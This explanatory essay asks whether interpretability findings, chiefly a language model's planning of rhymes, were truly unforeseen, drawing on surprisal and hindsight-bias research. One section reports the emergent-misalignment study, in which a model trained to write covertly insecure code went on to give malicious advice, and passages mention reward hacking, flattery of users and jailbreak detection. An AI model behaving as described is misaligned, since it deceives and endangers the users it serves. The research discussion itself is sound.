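# Judging whether an interpretability finding was genuinely unanticipated

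## Interpretability findings and why surprise is claimed for them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it, not only its inputs and outputs. The field exists because no one designs that computation. The developers of a large language model choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well.

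Researchers who look for these mechanisms often report being surprised by what they find. Some also use the surprise as evidence for searching a network with as few assumptions as possible, arguing that this reveals things nobody would have thought to test for. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the findings really were unforeseen, and the people who judge this usually know the result already.

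### Features, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A language model processes text as tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and produces one token at a time. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Attention components move information between token positions, and blocks of artificial neurons transform it within each position. Interpreting neurons one by one mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

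Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activity, often a direction in the space of activations, that corresponds to something recognisable in the input or output, such as Arabic text or the state of Texas. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It turns an activation vector x into a code z, and rebuilds from z an approximation x̂. In one common version, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, set out, training minimises

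L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance. The code z can have many more entries than x, but only a few are non-zero for any one token. Nobody supplies a list of concepts, so a person or another language model labels an entry afterwards by reading the passages on which it is largest and describing what they have in common.

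A list of active features does not explain how a model arrives at an answer. To study this, Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features reproduce the output of the model's neuron blocks and can replace them. The largest one they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. With a transcoder, they can draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by its linear effect on the target. Because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the edges arriving at a feature add up to that feature's total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing nine nodes in ten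 and reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A researcher then labels and groups the remaining nodes by hand.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple case. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin, and the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to features that promote the word "Austin". Because the graph is of the stand-in, it only suggests what the model itself does. To check it, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features instead, and the model answered Sacramento. They also warn that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

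### Open-ended search and hypothesis testing

An older way to look inside a model, which takes fewer resources, is to decide first what to look for. The standard tool is the linear probe. A researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and fits a linear classifier to the model's activations on those examples. If the classifier works on new examples, the activations carry information about the concept. A probe tests only for the concept the researcher picked.

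In a joint overview by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues distinguish supervised methods, which test a specific hypothesis, from unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which generate hypotheses. They regard the two as complementary. Mechanisms can be hard to guess in advance, so one first looks at the data with few assumptions and then runs targeted experiments. Naturalists similarly catalogued finch beaks before anyone had a theory of evolution to test on them.

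"Open-ended" is a matter of degree here. The researcher does not have to supply the mechanism, but someone still chooses the prompt, the output token to trace back from, and each feature's label.

### The running example: a rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known finding from this kind of search concerns how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They describe two ways a model might do this. If it improvises, it writes the second line without regard to the rhyme until it reaches the last word, then picks one that rhymes and makes sense. If it plans, it represents candidate last words before it begins the line, and these shape the words leading up to the end.

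The researchers traced the causes of the output "rabbit". An important group of them were at the line break, before the first word of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by promoting features for comparison phrases. These made the word "like" more probable, and "like" leads easily to "like a starving rabbit".

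Interventions at the line break supported this reading. When the second line began "His hunger was", suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the model's ending from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". In other tests, run 500 times per condition, the researchers either fixed everything but the ending or let the model write the whole second line.

| Intervention at the line break | Line fixed up to "starving" | Whole second line rewritten |
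|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73% |

In the most striking cases, removing "rabbit" yields "habit" and adding "green" yields "green", but the table's results are more mixed. When the model was free to write the whole line, suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending, but the share of lines ending in "habit" also fell. Lines ending in "it" replaced about a third of those lost, and various other endings replaced the rest. The "green" result is stronger because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", yet the model rearranged the line to end with it. The same kind of steering had no effect at any token other than the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems,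 injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line with that ending in 70% of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have lacked the right features for the rest, or the model may not always plan.

Later work on open models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a mixed picture:

- *What’s the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits that parallel the ones in Haiku.
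- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that the larger models it covers begin the second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through, and only then does information about the rhyme move across from the first line.
- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes, trained on 1,000 synthetic couplets to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations. The probes do well at the line break in larger models, and the pattern emerges with scale.
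- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that interventions at the line break left the rhyme unchanged across 8,640 composed lines. The models it tests settle the rhyme when they reach the last word, but they are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the original, by its own estimate.

The original finding therefore concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku on some couplets, and the general claim that language models plan their rhymes goes well beyond it. The probing work reached the same result by a different method. Once someone has suggested that the rhyme might be present at the line break, a thousand couplets and a linear classifier are enough to look for it. Lindsey and colleagues had sketched such a test in a footnote.

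### What the surprise is used for

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the two papers for general readers, lists the couplet first among the results that surprised the team, which had expected to find improvisation. It adds that the "build a microscope" approach reveals "many things we wouldn't have guessed going in", and that this will matter more as models grow more sophisticated.

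Lindsey and colleagues argue that because networks learn with little supervision, they may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. Hypotheses are often easy to test, so the hard part will often be thinking of the right one. A tool that shows the mechanism without researchers specifying what to look for helps most at that point. The argument depends on the tool having already revealed mechanisms that researchers would not have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues answer "yes" to whether it has, but they call that answer subjective and acknowledge that they had not preregistered any hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

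A second argument for attribution graphs depends much less on surprise. The work of guessing and probing is roughly the number of guesses times the work of testing each one, and some probes are laborious to build. With a trained transcoder, a practised researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, on prompts where the method works. This would be a reason to use attribution graphs even if every result had been predictable, but training the transcoder takes a lot of compute.

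Surprise matters more in the debate over sparse autoencoders because by 2025 they had done badly at several other jobs. Peng and colleagues review the failures. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, sparse autoencoder features added nothing to a plain classifier on the model's own activations. In another, which covered 500 concepts, simple baselines detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting or fine-tuning was a better way to make a model write about them. Part of the explanation is that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations contains less information than the activations themselves.

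They reply that all of these tasks involve acting on known concepts, where someone names a concept as the input and the tool must detect or produce it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering unknown concepts, where the concept is the output. Their two main examples are a system that proposes what makes news headlines attract readers, and the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the couplet. They call the ways the model completes such tasks "difficult to forecast", and take this to show that the analysis requires discovery. They add that errors do less harm in this role, because a researcher can check a proposed concept afterwards. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, keeps the argument under a shorter title.

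The word "unknown" has two meanings in this argument. It can mean that the user did not have to specify the concept, which is clearly true of the rhyme at the line break. It can also mean that nobody would have thought to specify the concept, which is a claim about people. A method can return a concept that its user never specified but that many researchers in the field would have suggested if asked.

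Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that the detector had not met in training. They had expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to handle the unfamiliar jailbreaks better than ordinary linear probes. Instead, the linear probes were close to perfect on them, and the sparse probes did worse. Based on this and other groups' negative results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

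The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a question mark was enough to identify an example as harmless. The team was unsure how much credit the features deserved for this, since other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

In an exchange on social media about these results, Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, defended unsupervised learning as "the only way to actually learn something new". Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that people had originally hoped sparse autoencoders would do much more: find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply, and ideally break a model down completely into its concepts. The team had tested the last two. Finding unknown unknowns, Nanda said, "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Sam Marks, who copied the exchange into the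 comments under the post, estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody was anticipating.

People who disagree about sparse autoencoders mostly agree that their most promising use is discovery, and the case for it relies on examples like the couplet. If those findings were foreseeable, they support open-ended search less than its advocates claim, because someone could have written down the hypothesis and tested it with a probe. The newer tools would then only be faster and more convenient. If the findings were not foreseeable, critics who call them obvious are mistaken, and are probably influenced by already knowing the answer. Some parts of a finding may also be more foreseeable than others. A person might well have guessed that a model plans its rhymes, but not that "rabbit" features at a line break would promote comparison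 phrases.

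## What "unanticipated" means: by whom, by when, and how specifically

Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the couplet finding was foreseeable. One may mean foreseeable by the team at Anthropic, and the other by anyone who has written a poem. They may also have different parts of the finding in mind.

A finding is unanticipated only relative to a named group of people, a named date, and a particular level of description. It qualifies if, before that date, the group gave the finding, stated at that level, a low probability or had not considered it. The level of description is how specific the statement is, from "the model plans" to the exact mechanism and where it is in the model.

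### The four parts of the claim

The definition relates a finding, a group, a date and a level of description. A claim that lacks any of them is untestable.

A claim of surprise can be checked only if it is about a specific finding. A researcher who says that a method keeps producing surprises may be describing their experience accurately, but no earlier forecast or forum post could contradict that claim.

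The group matters because surprise depends on what a person already believes. The encyclopedia article *Surprise* (Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, 2012) gives the example of Mary, who is surprised when Bill walks into her office because she believes he is at a conference abroad, while Bill is not surprised. The size of the group also determines how hard the claim is to refute. The argument that open-ended search finds things nobody would have thought to test for covers a whole field, so a dated note from one researcher who had thought of the test is enough to refute it for that finding. A claim that most members of one team expected something else is more modest, and would still be true if a few members had expected the finding.

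The date has to fall before the group learned the result, and preferably before the first hints of it, because a team that has spent a month looking at suggestive graphs no longer has the expectations it started with. The date is also of little use without some record from that time. In *genericmodel's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user genericmodel discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and called it "totally predictable 3 years ago" that this would still seem to work on today's models. Another participant asked whether genericmodel had really given no probability to its failing by now. In reply, genericmodel said that the probability had been above zero but probably not very high, and that it was difficult to say in retrospect without guesses written down at the time for each level of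 capability.

How specifically a finding is described determines which forecasts count as having anticipated it. If the level of detail isn't fixed beforehand, an advocate can describe the finding so precisely that no forecast matches, a critic can describe it so vaguely that one does, and neither can be shown to be wrong.

### New, unsought, counterintuitive and important

People often call a finding unanticipated when they mean something else about it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who introduced the term "serendipity" to the social sciences, combined several of these meanings in one idea. As Foster and Ellis (2014), in *Serendipity and its study*, recount, Merton wrote in 1948 of a "serendipity pattern", in which a researcher observes an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" and uses it to develop a new theory or extend an old one. Merton explained the three adjectives as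 follows:

- The datum is unanticipated if research meant to test one hypothesis yields, as a by-product, an unexpected observation that bears on theories not in question at the start.
- It is anomalous if it seems inconsistent with prevailing theory or with other established facts.
- It is strategic if it has implications for more general theory.

Merton's first condition requires both that nobody expected the observation and that nobody was looking for it, but a discovery can be unexpected even when someone was looking for it. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, collected 118 examples of serendipitous discovery, starting from Merton's own papers, and classified them by what the researchers were looking for and what their discovery solved. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade looking for a way to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.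 He found what he was looking for, but in a way he did not foresee. Merton accepted such cases. Horace Walpole, who coined "serendipity" in 1754, had reserved it for things the discoverer was not looking for, which Merton thought too restrictive.

A finding can also be unsought but predictable. The DeepMind team was not looking for the flaw that sparse autoencoder features exposed in its training data, but researchers already knew of similar flaws, so an experienced colleague might well have expected one. Everything an unsupervised method returns is unsought in this sense, so being unsought is not evidence that such a result was unexpected.

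A finding can be new, in that nobody has reported it before, without being unanticipated. Physicists first detected the Higgs boson in 2012, but theorists had predicted it in 1964. The detection was also one of the most important results in physics for decades, so a finding can be important without being surprising. Presumably nobody predicted the "gremlin green" endings in the steering tests on the couplet, but they are unimportant because nothing depends on them.

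A counterintuitive finding conflicts with something people believe deeply. *Why do we feel surprise?*, from the Italian cognitive science institute ISTC, distinguishes a simple mismatch with an expectation from astonishment, in which an event contradicts long-held beliefs. Its example of astonishment is a police officer arriving to arrest someone who has done nothing, which contradicts the belief that honest people do not get arrested. A finding can be counterintuitive even when it is expected. Physicists confidently predict that a fast-moving clock will run slow, and most people still find this counterintuitive. The couplet may be the opposite case, unexpected but not counterintuitive. Anthropic's team had expected improvisation, but the result is easy to accept once one has heard it because many human poets choose a rhyme before they write the line. We can infer little from that about whether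 anyone would have predicted it.

### Predicted otherwise, thought unlikely, or never considered

Reisenzein and colleagues divide unexpected events into two kinds. An event is "misexpected" if it conflicts with a specific belief, usually an explicit one. For example, Mary hears a knock and expects Bob, but Bill comes in. An event is unexpected "in the strict sense" if the person had no explicit belief about it at the time but it conflicts with their background beliefs. For example, Bill comes in when Mary expects no visitor in particular and thinks he is abroad.

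For research findings, where people can write down possibilities in advance, three cases are more useful:

- The group predicted otherwise. It expected a specific result and got a different one.
- The group had listed the result but thought it unlikely, perhaps without favouring any single alternative.
- The group had never considered the result. It was an unconsidered hypothesis, missing from everyone's list.

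By Anthropic's account, the main finding about the couplet belongs to the first case, since the team predicted improvisation. It is a poor example of the third, a hypothesis nobody had considered, because planning is the obvious alternative to improvisation and Lindsey and colleagues set the two out side by side. This weakens the couplet as evidence for open-ended search, since only a finding nobody had considered is evidence that a tool found something the researchers could not have asked about. The route through comparison phrases is a more plausible example of such a finding.

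Probability is a good measure for the first two cases. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.85 to improvisation and 0.15 to planning, and the model turns out to plan. The 0.15 shows how unexpected the result was to that forecaster, and we can compare it with other people's numbers. Over many findings, we can also check whether results given a probability of 0.15 happened about 15% of the time.

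It works badly for hypotheses that nobody considered, and the reason is visible in how a probability for an observation comes about. In *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), which models how surprise affects learning, the probability of an observation x is an average over everything the person thinks might be true. For a list of separate hypotheses, this is

P(x) = Σ P(h) · P(x | h)

Here P(h) is the person's belief in hypothesis h, and P(x | h) is the probability of the observation if h is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list, so it has no term for a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

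None of the ways to patch this works well. Giving the missing hypothesis a probability of zero makes all unconsidered hypotheses equally and infinitely surprising. Another option is to add an entry for "something else" with a probability of, say, 0.1. That number is the chance that the list is incomplete, and it is the same whether the missing hypothesis turns out to be trivial or revolutionary. Asking people how likely they think the hypothesis is puts it on their list, so their answers no longer show whether they would have thought of it.

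Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that a surprise is a sign that the model a person was using to assign probabilities has broken down, and that improbability alone does not make an event surprising. If that is right, a probability taken from the old model is a poor guide to how surprising the result was.

A better test for an unconsidered hypothesis is to have people write down everything they can think of before they see the result. Suppose 40 researchers each list every way a model might produce a rhyme, and none of them mentions comparison phrases. If they are a random sample of their field, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the field would have mentioned them under the same conditions. People given five minutes will list fewer ideas than people given a day and a cash prize for the best answer.

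### Surprisal and the level of description

Where people did give probabilities, surprisal puts them on a convenient scale. The surprisal of a result with probability p is

s = −log₂ p

measured in bits. A result that was certain has a surprisal of 0. A fair coin landing heads has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) lists this measure as Shannon surprise, after the mathematician Claude Shannon. *Balancing New Against Old Information* computes it from the person's current model of the world. The number therefore belongs to a person at a particular time, which is why the definition of "unanticipated" needs a group and a date.

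In this invented example, a forecaster who has seen no results gives probabilities to three statements about how a language model writes a couplet. Each statement includes the one above it and adds detail.

| Statement | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about later words | 0.8 | 0.32 bits |
| The model chooses the rhyme before the line | 0.2 | 2.32 bits |
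| Candidate rhymes sit at the line break and shape the words between | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |

If the third statement is true, so are the other two. The same person can truthfully report little surprise or a lot about the same experiment, depending on which statement they consider.

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. For any statement A and any added detail B,

s(A and B) = s(A) + s(B given A)

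The last term is never negative, so adding detail cannot lower surprisal, and adding uncertain detail raises it. In the table, the second statement has a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 if the first is true, which adds 2 bits. The third has a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 if the second is true, which adds 2 more. A researcher could make the surprisal of any finding as high as they liked by specifying layers, feature strengths and exact wording.

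High surprisal alone is little evidence that a finding was unanticipated. Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, or a surprisal of 20 bits, yet the result amazes nobody because every other sequence was equally improbable. Judging a finding therefore requires comparing it with alternatives described in as much detail.

Suppose two forecasters both give 0.05 to the mechanism in the bottom row. The first spreads the probability evenly over 20 detailed mechanisms, so each possible result has a surprisal of 4.32 bits and the actual one is no more surprising than any other. Only the second forecaster is seriously wrong, having given 0.6 to one rival, in which the model picks the rhyme only at the last word, and 0.05 to each of eight others, including the true one. This forecaster's average surprisal, weighting each possible result by its probability,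 was only 2.17 bits, compared with 4.32 bits for the actual result. The true mechanism also received a twelfth of the probability of the favourite, a difference of 3.58 bits.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* describes a similar comparison called "Bayes factor surprise", which behaves like the difference between two surprisals for the same observation, one under the person's current beliefs and the other under their prior beliefs. Detail that is equally improbable under both cancels out, so adding more does not inflate the result.

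These comparisons leave open which level to use, but for the argument about open-ended search, the most relevant is the one at which somebody could have built a test. Someone who had predicted only the top row of the table would know to look for information about later words, but not which words or where in the text. Someone who had predicted the middle row could have probed for the rhyme word at the line break, even without foreseeing the effect on the words in between.

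### Was emergent misalignment foreseeable?

A dispute over another finding shows how much the judgment that a result was unanticipated can depend on how specifically the result is described. In *Emergent Misalignment*, first released in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to insert security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave malicious answers, such as telling users to harm themselves. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment and called it "a surprising instance of out-of-distribution generalization", meaning that the behaviour spread far beyond the kind of data they had trained on.

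In the thread that genericmodel started, two commenters disagreed about whether emergent misalignment should have surprised anyone. One had always assumed that current training methods would generalise "in a ton of crazy ways", and saw emergent misalignment as one example of that expected category. This commenter thought any particular case of bad generalisation would have some interesting structure, so the structure of this one was no reason to treat it as special.

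The other commenter agreed that complex systems nobody understands will probably misbehave in unexpected ways, but argued that the specific form of the misbehaviour here had changed common views. People had pictured a misaligned model as alien and inscrutable, but these models behaved more like cartoon villains. The cause seemed to be malicious characters in the text the model first learned from, rather than a badly designed reward. The effect also appeared in base models, which have had no safety training, and a small amount of training on secure code could largely reverse it.

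This second commenter did reason from categories in other cases. They found it unsurprising that models flatter their users, because flattery is an instance of reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Researchers had known of reward hacking since at least 2016, when a system playing a boat-racing game did it. But reward hacking is a more predictive category than strange generalisation. A forecaster who knows about reward hacking can expect models to do whatever earns a high score, which means flattery if users reward agreement. Knowing about strange generalisation doesn't help a forecaster work out which behaviour to expect. The first commenter's examples of what might have happened were a model that cares about wireheading (tampering with its own reward), one that follows an incomprehensible moral principle, and one that tries very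 hard to predict the next token; they did not include a model that acts like a villain after learning to write bad code.

Both commenters can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.95 to "narrow training will sometimes cause strange, broad misbehaviour" and divides it evenly among 50 specific forms, so that each gets 0.019. The general result then has a surprisal of 0.07 bits, and each specific form has a surprisal of 5.72 bits. This person anticipated the category but not the form that occurred, though any of the other 49 forms would have surprised them just as much, as with the coin tosses.

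The second commenter's case is strongest if the field was not so evenly divided. Suppose researchers in 2022 had been asked only whether broad misbehaviour would look alien or recognisably human. If most would have said alien, the human form contradicted their expectation on a question where "human" was a serious alternative. If they had no view, it was just one possibility among many. The thread contains recollections of what people believed but no dated forecasts, which isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

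The two commenters also differ about what to learn from the result, which surprisal does not measure. *Balancing New Against Old Information* measures this separately as Bayesian surprise, the distance between a person's beliefs before and after an observation. The first commenter's beliefs barely changed: the main lesson, they think, is still that we have very little ability to predict or control how systems misgeneralise, and it would be a mistake to think a small fix for this one case deals with the problem. The second thought the result should change which kinds of misbehaviour researchers expect and how they try to prevent them. One can agree with the first about the danger of overconfidence and still accept the second's point that few people had described this form of misbehaviour in advance.

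Referees disagreed in a similar way when *Nature* reviewed Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, according to the reports published with the paper. One found the step from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", because the two look so different on the surface. Another had at first called the observations original, but objected after the first revision that they were not surprising. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had shown that a single direction in a model's activations governs whether it refuses harmful requests. The referee argued that, given this result, one would expect that training on a narrow dataset could make a model unlearn refusal, and that the effect would spread to other subjects. The referee thought this severely limited the paper's novelty, since its scientific value seemed to depend entirely on the finding being surprising.

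Betley and co-authors replied that the referee was describing a different phenomenon. A model that has lost its refusals helps users who ask for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers even when the user asked for nothing harmful. They compared the two directly in the paper and found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from those trained on insecure code.

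The referee has a good case if the finding is described as "narrow training can undo a model's safety training broadly", and the supporting evidence predates the discovery. But the 2024 result does not lead to the more specific prediction that the model becomes malicious without being asked. The referee concluded that the effect "seems readily explicable through prior findings", which is a weaker claim than that anyone would have predicted it from those findings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect.

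## Hindsight bias: how knowing a result changes the memory of what was expected

People who argue over whether emergent misalignment or the rhyming couplet was foreseeable already know the result, so hindsight bias makes their judgments unreliable. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was or how strongly one had predicted it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by asking students about wars, politics and general knowledge, and sometimes by asking people about research results.

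### The first experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of one of four events whose endings they were unlikely to know: the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. One group learned nothing about the ending. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four received false information. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the description.

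The table shows the averages for one set of students who judged the war, in groups of 20. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows how much the surprisal of each outcome fell.

| Outcome | Students who knew no outcome | Students who believed this outcome | Surprisal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 0.76 bits |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 0.85 bits |
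| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 0.57 bits |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 1.13 bits |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which gave 24 comparisons. Believing that an outcome had happened raised its judged probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its judged odds. It also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won thought it quite relevant that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant.

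People can be right to raise the probability of an outcome after learning that it happened, because the outcome is evidence. Someone who has drawn two red balls and two blue ones from an urn, putting each back, should think blue somewhat more likely after drawing a third blue. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. Their answers should have matched those of the uninformed group, but in 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 9.2 points on average. They either did not notice that the information had changed their judgment or could not undo the change.

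In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the others' foresight in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. A critic who claims that a field should have seen a result coming is making a similar judgment.

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied students who, unlike these, had made their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students wrote down probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers asked them without warning to recall those probabilities, and then to say which of the events had happened.

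The students tried to recall the probabilities they had written down. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of them recalled numbers that were too high more often than too low. That share was 67% after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% recalled numbers that were too low more often than too high, which could easily be chance.

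The errors removed most of the surprises from the students' memories, so many no longer knew they had been surprised. The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But of the events they remembered putting below 30%, they believed hardly any had happened.

Making a forecast also gave little protection. Other students, who had made no forecast and had to say afterward what they would have predicted, made much the same errors. Writing down a prediction therefore protects a researcher only if someone later rereads it.

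### Judging the results of research

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, tested whether hindsight bias also affects how people judge scientific findings. All participants read how an experiment was designed. One group then learned its result, and the other imagined that the experiment had come out that way. The group that knew the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to give the same result. Both groups were considering the same result, so whether it was real or hypothetical should have made little difference to how surprising it was.

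Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's three experiments with 608 participants and found the bias again, with an average effect of d = 0.40. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means there is about a 61% chance that a random person who knows the result will be more confident in it than a random person who does not. The effect is modest, and many individuals will not show it. Their study is the only replication of Slovic and Fischhoff listed in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

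Chen and colleagues also repeated Fischhoff's test of whether people can ignore an outcome, with 890 participants, and found a larger effect of 0.60. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications of this test, both from projects that combined it with a study of depressive symptoms. In one, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered direct replication with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all their comparisons.

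In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023), Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues also expected to find the bias but mostly did not. They gave people short accounts of four psychology studies, on subjects such as television and language delay in children. Some read no result, some read the result, and some read the result with an explanation. Among 112 online workers, those who did not know the results reported the most surprise at all four studies, but the difference was statistically clear for only one. Among 166 psychology students, there was no clear difference in surprise. But everyone had to explain how the study could have come out another way before rating their surprise, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias they were trying to measure.

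Hindsight bias is well established across the literature as a whole. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reviews findings of it in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, from medical diagnosis to patent decisions. But the failures to find it are a good reason not to assume the bias has a fixed size. It would be wrong, for example, to halve the odds implied by someone's remembered probability and treat the result as what they had really believed.

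### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Hindsight bias covers several different errors. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three components:

- Memory distortion is a wrong recollection of one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Researchers can measure it only if they have a record of that judgment.
- Inevitability is a belief about the world, that nothing else could have happened in the circumstances ("It had to happen").
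- Foreseeability is a belief about oneself, that one knew or could have known ("I knew it would happen").

One of these components can occur without another. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in a journal editorial also called *Hindsight Bias*, cite a study of Leipzig's failed bid for the Olympic Games, in which people saw the failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Roese and Vohs think the components are only partly separate, and say the evidence on how the components are connected is sparse.

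Memory distortion is the main danger when researchers report what they expected, because they are relying on memory. A researcher who was almost sure that a model improvises its rhymes may later remember serious doubts. Researchers may also misremember when their expectations changed. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched or read about a series of events and repeatedly estimated how likely a certain ending was. After learning the ending, they tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the pattern of their growing confidence but placed each increase earlier than it had happened. The events lasted less than a minute. If the same happens over a long project, a researcher who began to suspect that the model plans its rhymes after a month of studying attribution graphs may remember suspecting it from the start.

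Learning about related discoveries may also distort memory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only for other objects of the same kind. An interpretability researcher trying to recall what they believed in 2024 may likewise have trouble setting aside what they have since read about many other models and mechanisms.

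A reader who calls a finding obvious has usually made no forecast to misremember. Instead, the result seems inevitable, which makes the reader feel they could have predicted it. Both impressions are stronger when the result is easy to explain. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods, some with their real results and some with the results reversed. People rated a result as more obvious if it came with an explanation.

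Interpretability papers nearly always explain the result they report, since the explanation is what the researchers were looking for. A reader of the couplet study learns that the model plans and a moment later sees how, which is probably when a finding looks most obvious. The *Nature* referee who objected that earlier findings could explain emergent misalignment may have been right. But it is far easier to explain a known result than to predict which of several equally explainable results will occur.

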